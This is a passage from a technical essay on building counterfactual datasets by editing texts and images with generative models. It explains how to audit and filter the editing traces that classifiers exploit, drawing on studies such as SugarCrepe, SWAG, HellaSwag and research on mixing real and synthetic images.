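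One test of the double rewrite added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and varied the share of words affected. Typos should lower the reward model's scores, but the true effect of an initial vowel should be about zero. Comparing the average scores of reviews with and without an initial vowel made the vowel appear to lower the score, and so did comparing each original with one rewrite. Both errors grew as the typos became more frequent. The double rewrite kept the estimate near zero at every typo rate.

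Reber and colleagues also estimated how much the length of a review affected the output of a sentiment classifier, which they used in place of the reward model. They selected samples of 9,374 reviews, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% across samples while lowering the share for negative reviews to zero. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Single rewrites also gave a small estimate, but it became more negative as the correlation between length and sentiment grew.

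Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost roughly $60. Some rewrites failed because the attribute did not suit the text. For example, GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, which left a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". GPT-4o also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them, until the prompt included an instruction not to.

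### From measuring to training

To train on double rewrites, the team would drop the originals and pair each first rewrite with a second rewrite made from it. A hateful comment would become harmless in the first rewrite and hateful again in the second.

If the first assumption held exactly, only the target concept could predict the label in such pairs. The off-target features would follow the same distribution under both labels, whatever the rest of the comment contained, and the features that rewriting never changes would be identical within each pair. The second assumption, which concerns the scoring model, would then be unnecessary because the data would contain nothing misleading for any classifier to combine.

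But the first assumption must hold more strictly for training than for measurement. An average effect can be right if small errors in the two directions cancel, whereas a classifier can learn from any consistent difference between those errors. Rewriting twice doesn't remove traces that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the language model puts "it's important that" into most rewrites toward "harmless", the phrase will appear in the harmless half of the data whether texts are rewritten once or twice.

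The number of passes is another possible cue. If the team starts only with hateful comments, every harmless example has gone through the editor once and every hateful one twice. This difference is probably small, given the finding that most restyling happens in the first pass, but a classifier may still detect it. Starting with comments of both labels would balance the number of passes across the labels. However, a classifier that could tell one pass from two could still combine the number of passes with the topic to predict the label, as it could with the edited flag.

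The second rewrite also has to restore the same kind of hatred as the original comment. Once an insinuation about migrants has become a friendly remark, the editor can no longer see the insinuation and will invent something else. The hateful half of the training data would then contain hateful comments made up by the language model, with fewer of the misspellings, slurs and allusions that people on the website use. Giving the editor the original comment would help, but it might then copy the original, including the errors that the first pass had corrected.

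Nobody appears to have published a classifier trained on such pairs. The nearest attempt is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025), which studies reward models that favor long, vague, flattering, jargon-filled or list-like answers. It uses the double rewrite to build test pairs, but not training pairs. Each new training pair contains an unedited answer that people preferred and a rejected answer that GPT-4o rewrote to exaggerate one of these features. The rewritten answer is always the rejected one, so whether an answer was edited perfectly predicts its label within these pairs.

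Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the training still helped, reducing the share of test pairs on which reward models disagreed with most people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Both answers in each test pair had gone through an editor, so a model that had only learned to mark down rewritten text should have gained little. The models must have learned something about the exaggerated features, though possibly only how a language model exaggerates them. But disagreement rose for two of the five features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Training the same models on double rewrites would show how much of the overall drop and of these two increases comes from the edited flag.

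### Spreading several editors over the labels

Using several language models, or a mix of models and people, makes each editor's own habits less prominent in the data, but not the habits they share. Each editor has to contribute the same share of every label. Otherwise the classifier may learn to predict the label by recognizing the editor, which it can often do from prose alone. The team should assign comments to editors at random, separately for each label.

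Refusals can upset this balance. If one of three language models refuses to write hateful comments, it will contribute only harmless ones, even if the team assigned the work evenly. The team would then have to exclude that model from both directions.

A builder should match the number of edits within each combination of label and known content, not just within each label. Matton and colleagues edited short biographies of attorneys and paralegals to change the person's gender, and balanced the number of edited biographies between the two occupations. One of their test sets contains 291 biographies of each occupation, about half of them describing men. The paralegals started as 48 men and 243 women, and the attorneys as 243 men and 48 women. Reaching the final counts takes 98 edits that turn female paralegals into men and 97 that turn male attorneys into women. The totals are nearly equal,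 but every edited biography of a man belongs to a paralegal, and every edited biography of a woman to an attorney. This is harmless in a test set if the classifier never trained on it, but in a training set it would let a classifier predict occupation from gender and signs of editing.

Another approach is to remove the editor's style afterward. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that monitor language models, needed synthetic harmful prompts that didn't read like the model that wrote them. Its developers had a version of Mistral paraphrase about 7,000 texts by people, trained another model to turn each paraphrase back into something like the original, and then ran the synthetic prompts through that second model. The rewritten prompts were still slightly easier to detect than other harmful prompts for 20 of 24 monitoring systems, with a median difference of 2.8 points across all 24. Systems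 built on Mistral gained no more than the others, which suggests that little of Mistral's own style helped them. But the systems had not trained on these prompts, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier could learn to recognize them. A team using this method would have to apply it to texts with both labels, or the second model's style would become a new trace.

### Putting back what the editor should not have touched

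For photographs, the team can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the region it meant to edit. This removes most of the trace that an autoencoder leaves in the background, and it takes little work if the team already has a mask for the region. The trace inside the mask remains, so photographs of both labels need a generated region of similar size and position, which neutral edits can provide. A tight mask can also leave the racket's shadow behind, while a loose one leaves more generated content in the photograph.

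For text, the equivalent is to align the rewrite with the original word by word, keep the changes that flip the label, and restore the rest. In the running example, this might produce "migrants are valued members of our community, and it's important that they feel welcome at are schools!!" The original spelling and punctuation are back, but the stock phrase remains, and the polished prose is now followed by a misspelling. Such abrupt changes in style are like the border around an inpainted patch. If they appear mostly in harmless comments, they become a direction-specific trace.

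Some tasks make it easier to limit the edit. The prompt in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so any trace is confined to the premise. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first finds the passages that show the relevant feature and guides the editor toward them. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a looser method, discarding rewrites that share too few words with the original and, in some subject areas, those that don't preserve the numbers. A minimum overlap limits how much a rewrite can change, but it doesn't equalize the amount of editing between labels. If rewrites toward "harmless" keep 70% of the words and rewrites toward "hateful" keep 90%, a 60% minimum lets both through.

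### Saving every file the same way

Originals and edits should end up with the same format, dimensions and compression settings. The team should also match their earlier processing, including any previous compression. The simplest approach is to decode every photograph, resize it, and save it in a lossless format before any editing begins. Each original and its edit then start from the same file, and the team can save both with the same software at the end.

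Even then, the originals carry marks from earlier compression, which an edit that redraws the picture may partly erase. Shrinking all the photographs weakens these marks but also removes detail that may be needed to recognize a subtle target. Text has similar but smaller problems. Comments from a website and rewrites from a language model may use different quotation marks, dashes, line breaks or invisible characters, so the team should standardize these too.

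### Having another model check each edit

An editor sometimes fails to change the label, or changes too much. Matton and colleagues use a second model to catch this when they edit biographies:

1. Claude Opus rewrites the biography. Its instructions tell it to change nothing else, not even awkward phrasing, and allow it to declare an edit impossible.
2. Claude Sonnet sees the input, the rewrite and the target, and judges whether the rewrite is acceptable.
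3. If it is not, Claude Opus corrects it once and Claude Sonnet judges it again.
4. Five automatic checks confirm that the text changed, no word for the occupation remains, the words for gender fit the target, the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original, and no forbidden job title has appeared.
5. The researchers discard any rewrite that still fails.

The choice of judge affects how closely the estimated rate of label changes matches human judgment. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared 15 judge models with 90 people. Five language models had edited news items, film reviews and inference examples, and each judge estimated how often the label had changed. The judges that most often came closest to people were independent, meaning they were from a different model family than the editor, and had no extra training on the task. They were the closest to people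 2.17 times as often as they were the furthest. For independent judges with extra training on the task, the ratio was only 0.54, even though these judges were generally the most accurate on the original datasets.

By this standard, a judge from another developer would be better than one from the editor's own family. *RewardExplainer* uses GPT-5-mini to write the edits and both GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to score them. Using two judges reduces dependence on a single one, but one is the editor itself and the other comes from the same company.

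Even the best judge in the comparison by Wang and colleagues differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. For one set of film reviews, people thought 62% of the edits had changed the sentiment, while a judge's figure was about 86%. For inference, people accepted all the sampled edits, whereas judges accepted far fewer. The human figures come from only 45 examples per editor and dataset, and annotators often disagreed. The measure also counts any change of label as a success, even if the new label is not the one the editor was asked for. Still, gaps this large are a reason to have people label a sample of the edits in each direction, without knowing which label the editor was aiming for.

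A judge of either kind can catch a failed flip, a changed fact or an obvious off-target change, but not a statistical trace, because it sees one pair at a time and the trace is a property of the whole dataset. For example, a judge would rightly accept each of GPT-4's contradictions about swimming in a pool, since the trace lies only in how many there are. A more capable judge would have the same limitation, and if it favors tidy prose as the editor does, it may rate the rewrites with the strongest traces higher.

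Automatic limits on each edit can miss the same problem. Suppose every original has 100 words, every rewrite toward "harmless" has 125, and every rewrite toward "hateful" has 80. The rewrites are 1.25 and 0.8 times as long as the originals, so they all pass the length check of Matton and colleagues, but a classifier can label every rewrite correctly by counting words.

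## Auditing and filtering the pairs before training

Checks on single edits miss some traces of editing, so the team has to audit the whole dataset before training the main classifier. Most of the audit consists of training other classifiers on questions they can answer only if those traces carry information.

1. Divide the data into five parts, keeping every original in the same part as its edits. Train on four parts, test on the fifth, and rotate.
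2. Train a classifier to tell edited examples from untouched ones with the same label.
3. Train a classifier on the edited examples alone to tell which label the editor was aiming for, with the concept's words or region hidden.
4. Run partial-input tests.
5. Test single features against the label, such as words, length, fluency, file headers and frequency spectra.

### Why pairs have to stay together

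Splitting pairs at random between training and test data can hide a real editing trace. Suppose an original comment about a swimming pool is in the training data and its rewrite is in the test data. A classifier that has memorized the original as "untouched" may recognize the pool and label the rewrite untouched too. In five-fold cross-validation with random folds, about four in five test comments have their partner in the training data, so these errors can push a detector's accuracy down to chance or below.

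Random splits can also make it look as if there is a trace when there is none. If one harmless rewrite of a comment is in the training set and another is in the test set, a classifier can label the second correctly just by recognizing the comment.

Unpaired examples, such as comments from one thread or photographs of one match, can also share a source. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured the effect of this overlap on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes. They trained a random forest on features of the questions, without the videos. It scored 43.0% with random splits and 38.8% when all questions about one scene were kept on the same side of the split.

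### Detecting the edit and its direction

The edit detector has to compare examples with the same label, because after one-way editing the label alone reveals which comments are edited. A team that has only turned hateful comments into harmless ones has no edited comments that are still hateful, so it needs some neutral edits before it can test the hateful comments.

After two-way editing, a detector may still be able to separate edited comments from untouched ones by topic, even when the label is held fixed. In the earlier example, 450 of the 500 untouched hateful comments mention migrants, but only 50 of the 500 edited ones do. A detector could therefore reach 90% accuracy from the topic alone, even if the editor left no trace. The team can avoid this by sampling equal numbers from each combination of label and topic. It can also compare each comment with a neutral edit of itself, which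 keeps every topic matched, though neutral edits may leave fainter traces than edits that flip the label.

The direction detector receives only edited examples. For text, the team replaces each passage that carries the concept, whatever its length, with the same marker, because the size of a gap could reveal the label. For photographs, the team covers the place where the racket is or was with a box of fixed size. If a rewrite has changed nearly every word, little text remains, and the team can use length, punctuation and common words such as "that" instead.

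The topic can help this detector too, so its accuracy needs a baseline. The team can train the same kind of classifier on the originals, with the corresponding passages hidden, to predict which label the editor would aim for. If accuracy is 90% on the originals and 97% on the edits, the extra seven points probably come from the editor. The comparison is rough because any hatred left visible in either version also helps the classifiers predict the label.

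### Partial-input tests

In natural language inference, the team can withhold one of the two sentences, as in the hypothesis-only tests described earlier. Brown and colleagues show how to run such a test on a dataset with no separate training set. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of four fifths of a visual benchmark and scored it on the rest without images. They then subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning to separate its prior knowledge from what it learned from the dataset's patterns.

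On VSI-Bench, where more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", fine-tuning raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, the score hardly changed (34.2 before and 33.6 after), although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o seems to have used general knowledge to answer them, and the team would not fix this by changing how it builds the data.

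The test for VSI-Bench took about 36 minutes on one GPU. However, this kind of test can't detect a cue that depends on both the withheld part and the visible part. For example, a classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect that entailed hypotheses share more words with their premises.

### Testing one word

These classifiers can reveal a trace without identifying it. To find suspicious words, Gardner and colleagues count how often each word occurs with each label and compute

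z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5.

Suppose "community" occurs in 200 comments, 120 of them harmless. Then p̂ is 0.6 and z is 0.1/0.035, or about 2.8. That would be convincing if the team had tested only this word, but if it tests 5,000 words, some will reach 2.8 by chance. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate, here 1%, by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 4.6, so the audit does not flag "community."

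An audit should flag a word that the editor inserted to change the label, but counting every occurrence can hide the pattern. Suppose a word occurs 200 times. Of these occurrences, 160 come from pairs that have the word in both halves, and the editor added the other 40, always to make a comment harmless. The 160 shared occurrences split evenly between the labels because the two halves of a pair have opposite labels, so including them dilutes the evidence. Counting only the 40 insertions gives p̂ = 1 and z = 6.3, well above the threshold. The team should therefore count only the words that differ between the halves.

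More data makes a bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who discards a draft with probability r whenever a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then appears with the other label in 1/(2 − r) of its occurrences, however large the dataset. A writer who discards one such draft in three produces the 60% above. With 2,000 independent occurrences instead of 200, the same 60% gives a z of 8.9.

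A word's association with a label can also be statistically significant without being useful to a classifier. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023) applies a chi-square test, which handles several labels at once, to the main subjects and verbs of SNLI's hypotheses. When the subject was "man", 35.1% of hypotheses were contradictions, against 33.3% overall. That difference is highly significant (p = 6 × 10⁻⁹) but almost useless for prediction. "Sitting" is more useful, since 54.5% of the hypotheses with it were contradictions.

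Even a weak association between a word and a label can influence a model. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. For each label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest z than on the 50 with the lowest. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

The test can't show which words are traces of editing. Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review, because understanding language means combining words. Eisenstein responds to that argument in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) by calling for more clarity about what spurious correlations are and how they arise. For the hateful comments, a person has to read the flagged words and separate "vermin"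 from "community".

### What the test shows about edits

The same counting shows why edits need to flip the label about half of the time, as Gardner and colleagues' earlier result requires. Suppose 80% of the original film reviews that contain "horror" are negative. Suppose also that 90% of the edited reviews with the word inherited it from their originals, and that the editor inserted it in the other 10%, whose originals were half negative and half positive. If every edit flips the label, the negative share among edited reviews with "horror" is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50%, or 23%.

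| Edits that flip the label | Negative, originals with "horror" | Negative, edits with "horror" | Negative, both in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 23% | 51.5% |
| Half | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| None | 80% | 77% | 78.5% |

The first row shows how an audit can miss a cue. "Horror" is strongly associated with one label in the originals and the opposite label in the edits, as in the joint cue described earlier. The pooled figure is therefore close to 50%, and a test on the whole dataset finds almost nothing. The team should test the originals and edits separately as well as together.

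To check length, the team can count the pairs in which the harmless half is longer. To check fluency, it can count the pairs in which a language model assigns the harmless half a higher probability. The same formula applies to both counts, with n as the number of pairs. For images, the team can train a small decision tree on the fields of the file header or on the energy in each frequency band. Each feature's value for a test example must not depend on that example's label. To check this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the test labels and confirming that no feature changes.

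### False captions that give themselves away

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, give the clearest account of an audit followed by a repair. They studied benchmarks that test how well models, mostly versions of CLIP, match captions to photographs. Each question shows a photograph with its real caption and one or more false captions, generated by rules that replaced a word, swapped two words, shuffled the word order or inserted "not". A model was supposed to need the photograph to pick the real caption.

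Many of the false captions were absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues had two models choose between the captions without seeing the photograph. Vera chose the caption it scored as most plausible, and the other model chose the one it scored as most grammatical. The table compares the better of these two models with the best of 17 CLIP models, in percent correct. Questions in different rows offer different numbers of captions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

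| Task | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2 | 31.3 |
| ARO, relations | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr) | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0 | 70.4 |
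| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 | 77.0 |

The text-only models did best on nine of the ten tasks. This is the simplest kind of editing trace, since every false caption is edited and the edits are detectable from the text alone.

Hsieh and colleagues built a better benchmark, SugarCrepe, by asking ChatGPT to write fluent, logical false captions. ChatGPT replaced, swapped or added an object or attribute, or replaced a relation. The researchers left out negation because the word "not" would always identify the false caption. They then checked the generated captions against the photographs and removed any that were true. For 100 captions with swapped words, a human rater found ChatGPT's version more sensible in 68 cases and the rule-based version in four, with 28 ties.

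### A filter that makes the gaps symmetric

Better writing reduced the bias but did not guarantee its removal, so Hsieh and colleagues added a filter.

1. For each question, subtract the false caption's plausibility score from the true caption's. Do the same for grammar. Each gap lies between −1 and 1.
2. Treat the two gaps as coordinates, and divide the square they span into a grid of 100 by 100 cells.
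3. Pair each cell with its mirror image through the center, where both gaps have the opposite sign.
4. Keep all the questions in the emptier cell of each pair, and an equal number chosen at random from the fuller one.

A hypothetical example with 1,000 questions and a two-by-two grid shows the effect. The first and second rows mirror each other, as do the third and fourth.

| True caption more plausible | True caption more grammatical | Before | After |
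|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 500 | 100 |
| no | no | 100 | 100 |
| yes | no | 150 | 150 |
| no | yes | 250 | 150 |

Before filtering, choosing the more plausible caption is right for 650 questions (65%), and choosing the more grammatical one is right for 750 (75%). Afterward, each rule is right for 250 of the remaining 500. With such large cells, adding the two scores might still beat chance, because the score gaps could be larger on one side than on the other. The finer grid also matches the sizes of the gaps.

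The filter worked as intended. On the finished benchmark of 7,512 questions, Vera scored between 49% and 50% on every type of question, and the grammar model scored exactly 50%.

The team with the hateful comments could apply the same filter to its pairs, using length and fluency as the two scores. Symmetric gaps are not enough, though, because a hate classifier sees one comment at a time, whereas a model in SugarCrepe chooses between two captions. Suppose half of the team's pairs have a harmless comment of 20 words and a hateful one of 10, and the other half have a harmless comment of 30 words and a hateful one of 40. The gaps of +10 and −10 are symmetric, but a classifier could still predict every label from length, since all comments of 20 or 30 words are harmless and all those of 10 or 40 are hateful. The team therefore also has to compare the full distribution of each feature under the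 two labels.

### The gains that shrank

Researchers had reported large improvements from NegCLIP, a method that trains CLIP models on false captions made by the same kinds of rules. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with and without such captions and tested it on SugarCrepe and on an old-style benchmark that applies the rules from ARO and CREPE to the same photographs. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the false captions in training.

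| False captions in training | Old-style test, same rule | Closest SugarCrepe test |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Negation | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 (added words) |

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize the rules' output. When they trained a smaller network from scratch, it scored about 60% on both swapped-word tests without false captions in training. Adding false captions raised its score to 92.3% on the old-style test but only 68.4% on SugarCrepe. Because the network started from similar scores on both tests, this result counts against the explanation that SugarCrepe left less room for improvement, which was possible for fine-tuned CLIP because it starts from a higher score there. The models still improved somewhat on SugarCrepe in most cases, so they probably also learned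 a little about what the captions describe.

### Traces the filter couldn't see

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that they had removed only two biases and that others might remain. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found that others did remain. They trained a captioning model on images and text, then tested it without the images by having it pick the more probable caption. After fine-tuning on ordinary COCO captions, the model averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for a standard CLIP model that saw the images.

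The filter missed one trace of editing, the length of the caption. It had balanced plausibility and grammar scores, neither of which measures length directly. When ChatGPT adds an object, the false caption gets longer, and each extra word lowers the total probability that a language model assigns to the sentence. Comparing total probabilities from the language model LLaMA identified the true caption for 92.0% of these questions, while comparing the average per word did so for only 16.3%.

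The repair also failed against models closely related to the one Hsieh and colleagues had used for filtering. Udandarao and colleagues compared the grammar model with two others from the same software library and with a larger language model.

| Text-only model | Questions with an added object | Average over all types |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used in the filter | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| Related model (MRPC) | 88.5 | 67.8 |
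| Related model (QQP) | 96.6 | 68.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2 | 79.5 |

On questions with a replaced object, the best blind model, which sees only the text, got 71.6% and CLIP got 90.9%, so text alone doesn't solve everything. But Udandarao and colleagues consider filtering insufficient, because another model can always pick up a new difference between true and false captions. They recommend taking both kinds of caption from the same source, either human or generated. They also recommend several captions per image and questions that require matching several captions to several images. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) adds a second true caption for each image, written by a language model, so machine-written captions are no longer always false. Researchers still report results on the original benchmark. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) does so while warning that the benchmark can't measure sensitivity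 to wording or understanding of meaning.

### Adversarial filtering

The idea of using models to remove what models can exploit is older than SugarCrepe. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced adversarial filtering for questions that ask what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a description and four endings, of which one is real and, in most cases, a language model wrote the others. They generated 1,023 candidate endings for each context and then repeated three steps:

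1. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a group of simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, using length, probability, word choice and the order of common words.
3. In the test part, replace generated endings that the classifiers rejected easily with ones they found more convincing.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance, and crowd workers then checked the endings. The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% for people. They warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since the filter was based only on style.

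BERT appeared soon afterward and reached 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, so it could evidently detect differences that the simple classifiers had missed. When they used BERT as the filter on endings from SWAG's old generator, its accuracy never dropped below about 75%, because the candidate endings were too easy to tell from the real ones. With endings from a better generator, GPT, its accuracy fell to chance.

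The HellaSwag dataset used GPT to generate text and BERT-Large to filter it. BERT-Large answered 47.3% of the resulting questions correctly, while people answered 95.6% correctly. The filtering's effectiveness depended on the strength of the filter model. On a version filtered by the smaller BERT-Base, BERT-Large reached 63%.

Tests with newer models have since revealed problems that this filter missed. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate HellaSwag's validation set. It found language errors in 24.1% of the correct endings, and 68.6% of the questions had at least one wrong ending with such errors. When the researchers deleted the context, about 68% of models' answers stayed the same, and all ten models they compared still answered 18% of the questions correctly. Winogrande, whose answer options are single words, did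 much better. Without the question text, a model scored 49.8% on its two-way choices, which is about chance. Short options leave an editor little room to introduce habitual wording, but Winogrande's makers had also filtered it, which may explain part of the result.

### If the team filters anyway

A filter can still remove an editing artifact that the team has identified, as long as it drops whole pairs. Dropping only one example from a pair would bring back the correlations that the pair was meant to cancel.

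The team should compare the result with random removal of the same number of pairs, because fewer words reach significance in a smaller dataset. Brown and colleagues made this comparison on VSI-Bench. Their hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions and lowered a fine-tuned model's score without the videos from 44.7 to 32.0. The model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random removal left it at 12.4. Automatically removing the most guessable questions in repeated rounds raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7. The hand-written filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Similarly, a filter against long, polite rewrites might remove most comments on the topics that lead to them.

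After filtering, the team has to repeat the audit with a model from a different family, because the pairs that remain will almost inevitably pass an audit by the model that filtered them. If a strong trace specific to the direction of the edit remains in the second audit, changing the prompt or the editor is better than filtering again.

### How to read a result

A successful detector shows that the trace is available, but the real classifier may still learn the concept, as BERT did to some extent with the film reviews and Plumb and colleagues' networks did with the grey boxes. The risk depends on how much the trace would help the classifier predict the label. By the earlier calculation for comments about migrants, if an edit detector is 60% accurate, the joint cue is only 58% accurate and is unlikely to displace a concept that is easy to read. If the detector is 95% accurate, the joint cue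 is 86% accurate.

A detector may fail to find editing artifacts because it is too weak, as SWAG's simple classifiers were, because it had too little data, or because resizing removed the relevant detail from the images. The detector should therefore be at least as capable as the planned classifier, start from the same pretrained network, and receive its input at the same resolution.

The team can also plant a trace of known strength, for example by adding a stock phrase to 5% of the harmless rewrites. If the direction detector misses it, its failure to find other traces is weak evidence that there are none. With 1,000 independent test examples, a detector that has learned nothing will usually score between 47% and 53% by chance, so a score of 52% can't distinguish a clean dataset from one with a faint trace.

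## What classifiers trained on originals and edits have learned

To find out whether classifiers use the traces that an audit can detect, researchers have to train them on mixtures of original and edited examples and examine their errors. The best evidence of this kind comes from images. In text, several experiments found that training on edits helped less than hoped, but most of those results can be explained without traces.

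### Mixing real and synthetic images

Qraitem and colleagues tested their argument about synthetic images on three collections of photographs. In each one, some condition misleadingly tracks the label.

| Collection | What the network has to recognize | Misleading condition |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | whether a person is smiling | gender |
| UTK-Face | gender | age |
| SpuCo Animals | small dogs, big dogs, landbirds, waterbirds | indoors or outdoors, land or water |

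They discarded photographs until the condition matched the label in 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of each class (SpuCo Animals starts at 95%). Stable Diffusion 1.4 then generated images from short prompts that named the condition and the class. These images are not edits of the photographs, so the two do not form counterfactual pairs. The generated images may differ from the photographs in composition and content as well as in the artifacts left by the decoder, which probably makes them easier to recognize than careful edits.

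The researchers compared three methods, all using the same number of synthetic images. Two were the remedies from the earlier waterbird calculation. Uniform mixing makes every combination of class and condition equally common, and additive mixing adds a synthetic set that is itself balanced. The third was their own method, From Fake to Real, which trains the network on a balanced synthetic set first and on the photographs afterward.

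The table shows accuracy in percent on SpuCo Animals, averaged over the bias levels. "Average group" is the mean accuracy over all combinations of class and condition.

| Training | Worst group, real | Average group, real | Worst group, synthetic | Average group, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2 | 77.0 | – | – |
| Additive mixing | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 91.1 |
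| Uniform mixing | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 82.5 |
| Photographs, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 | – | – |
| Synthetic, then photographs | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 96.3 |

Mixing was much better than using the photographs alone, so whatever the networks learned about the source of an image did not cancel the benefit. But training in two stages raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points over uniform mixing and 24 over additive mixing. It also did better on CelebA-HQ with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, scoring 82.8% against 64.9% and 60.1% for the two mixing methods.

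Uniform mixing is the better test of whether the networks use the source, because under additive mixing the background alone still predicts the label.

The scores on synthetic images are also consistent with networks using a joint cue. Under additive mixing, only the photographs carry the misleading correlation. The worst group falls 28 points below the average on photographs but 10 points below it on synthetic images. Under uniform mixing, both sources carry a correlation, in opposite directions, and the gaps are similar (16 and 14 points). Networks that had learned a separate rule for each source would produce this pattern. However, synthetic images may simply be easier to classify, which would narrow the gap on them whatever the networks had learned.

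Qraitem and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal representations of real and synthetic images in two dimensions. The two kinds of image formed separate clusters after training on a mixture, but overlapped more after two-stage training. Maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction showed networks trained on mixtures responding to generator mistakes, such as a dog with three toes. These maps cover only a few pictures at the most extreme bias level.

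Images from newer generators still seem distinguishable from real photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers had a model describe real photographs, generated 32,200 images from the descriptions, and trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. The network did so with very high confidence, although many of the generated images looked photorealistic. The researchers also trained a classifier on correct labels for the synthetic images and inverted labels for the real ones, and took the result as further evidence that the two kinds barely overlap. A network that can apply opposite labeling rules to the two sources can also use the joint cue.

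### Whether pretraining explains the gain

The two-stage method might do better simply because it pretrains on more images. In an experiment by Qraitem and colleagues on CelebA-HQ, the worst group scored 58.9% without synthetic images. Pretraining on a synthetic set with the same bias as the photographs raised this to 69.6%, and pretraining on a balanced set raised it to 82.3%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from pretraining that did nothing to correct the bias. The rest came from balance, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the trace either, since both versions kept synthetic images and photographs in separate training stages.

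The reversed order in the table also keeps the sources apart, but its worst group did no better than under uniform mixing. Qraitem and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the synthetic images it saw last. Evidently, keeping the sources apart isn't enough to help the worst group, and finishing on photographs matters too. For the average group, however, both orders scored about 83% and both kinds of mixing about 76%, which is better evidence that mixing itself does harm.

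Another of their experiments is weak evidence against the idea that the networks failed mainly because they recognized which images were synthetic. They pixelated and blurred the synthetic versions of UTK-Face and added noise, which must have made the source more obvious. If that idea were right, this should have hurt mixing far more than two-stage training. Worst-group accuracy fell from 36.5% to 29.5% for uniform mixing, 40.2% to 32.9% for additive mixing, and 56.2% to 50.6% for two-stage training. The differences between these drops are small compared with the variation between runs. Perhaps the networks could already distinguish the sources perfectly, in which case a more obvious trace would make no difference.

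Tuning may have helped the two-stage method too. For each setting, the researchers chose whether to freeze the network's batch normalization in the second stage, an option that mixing didn't have. The lowest learning rate they list is 10⁻⁹ for the two-stage networks and 10⁻⁷ for the others. Training on the photographs at such a low rate would largely preserve what the network learned in the balanced first stage.

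Together, these results make it likely that the mixed networks used the source of an image to some extent. They don't establish how much of the 13-point difference this accounts for, or whether a network would do the same with local edits to real photographs.

### Edited inference data that added little

The text inference dataset of Kaushik and colleagues has 1,700 original examples and 6,600 revisions. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on all 8,300 examples. For comparison, they trained separate copies on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples and on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested every version on MultiNLI, which covers other kinds of text.

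Adding the revisions to the originals helped, but the resulting model did no better than one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Since writing a new example takes crowd workers about as long as revising an old one, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for revisions as training data.

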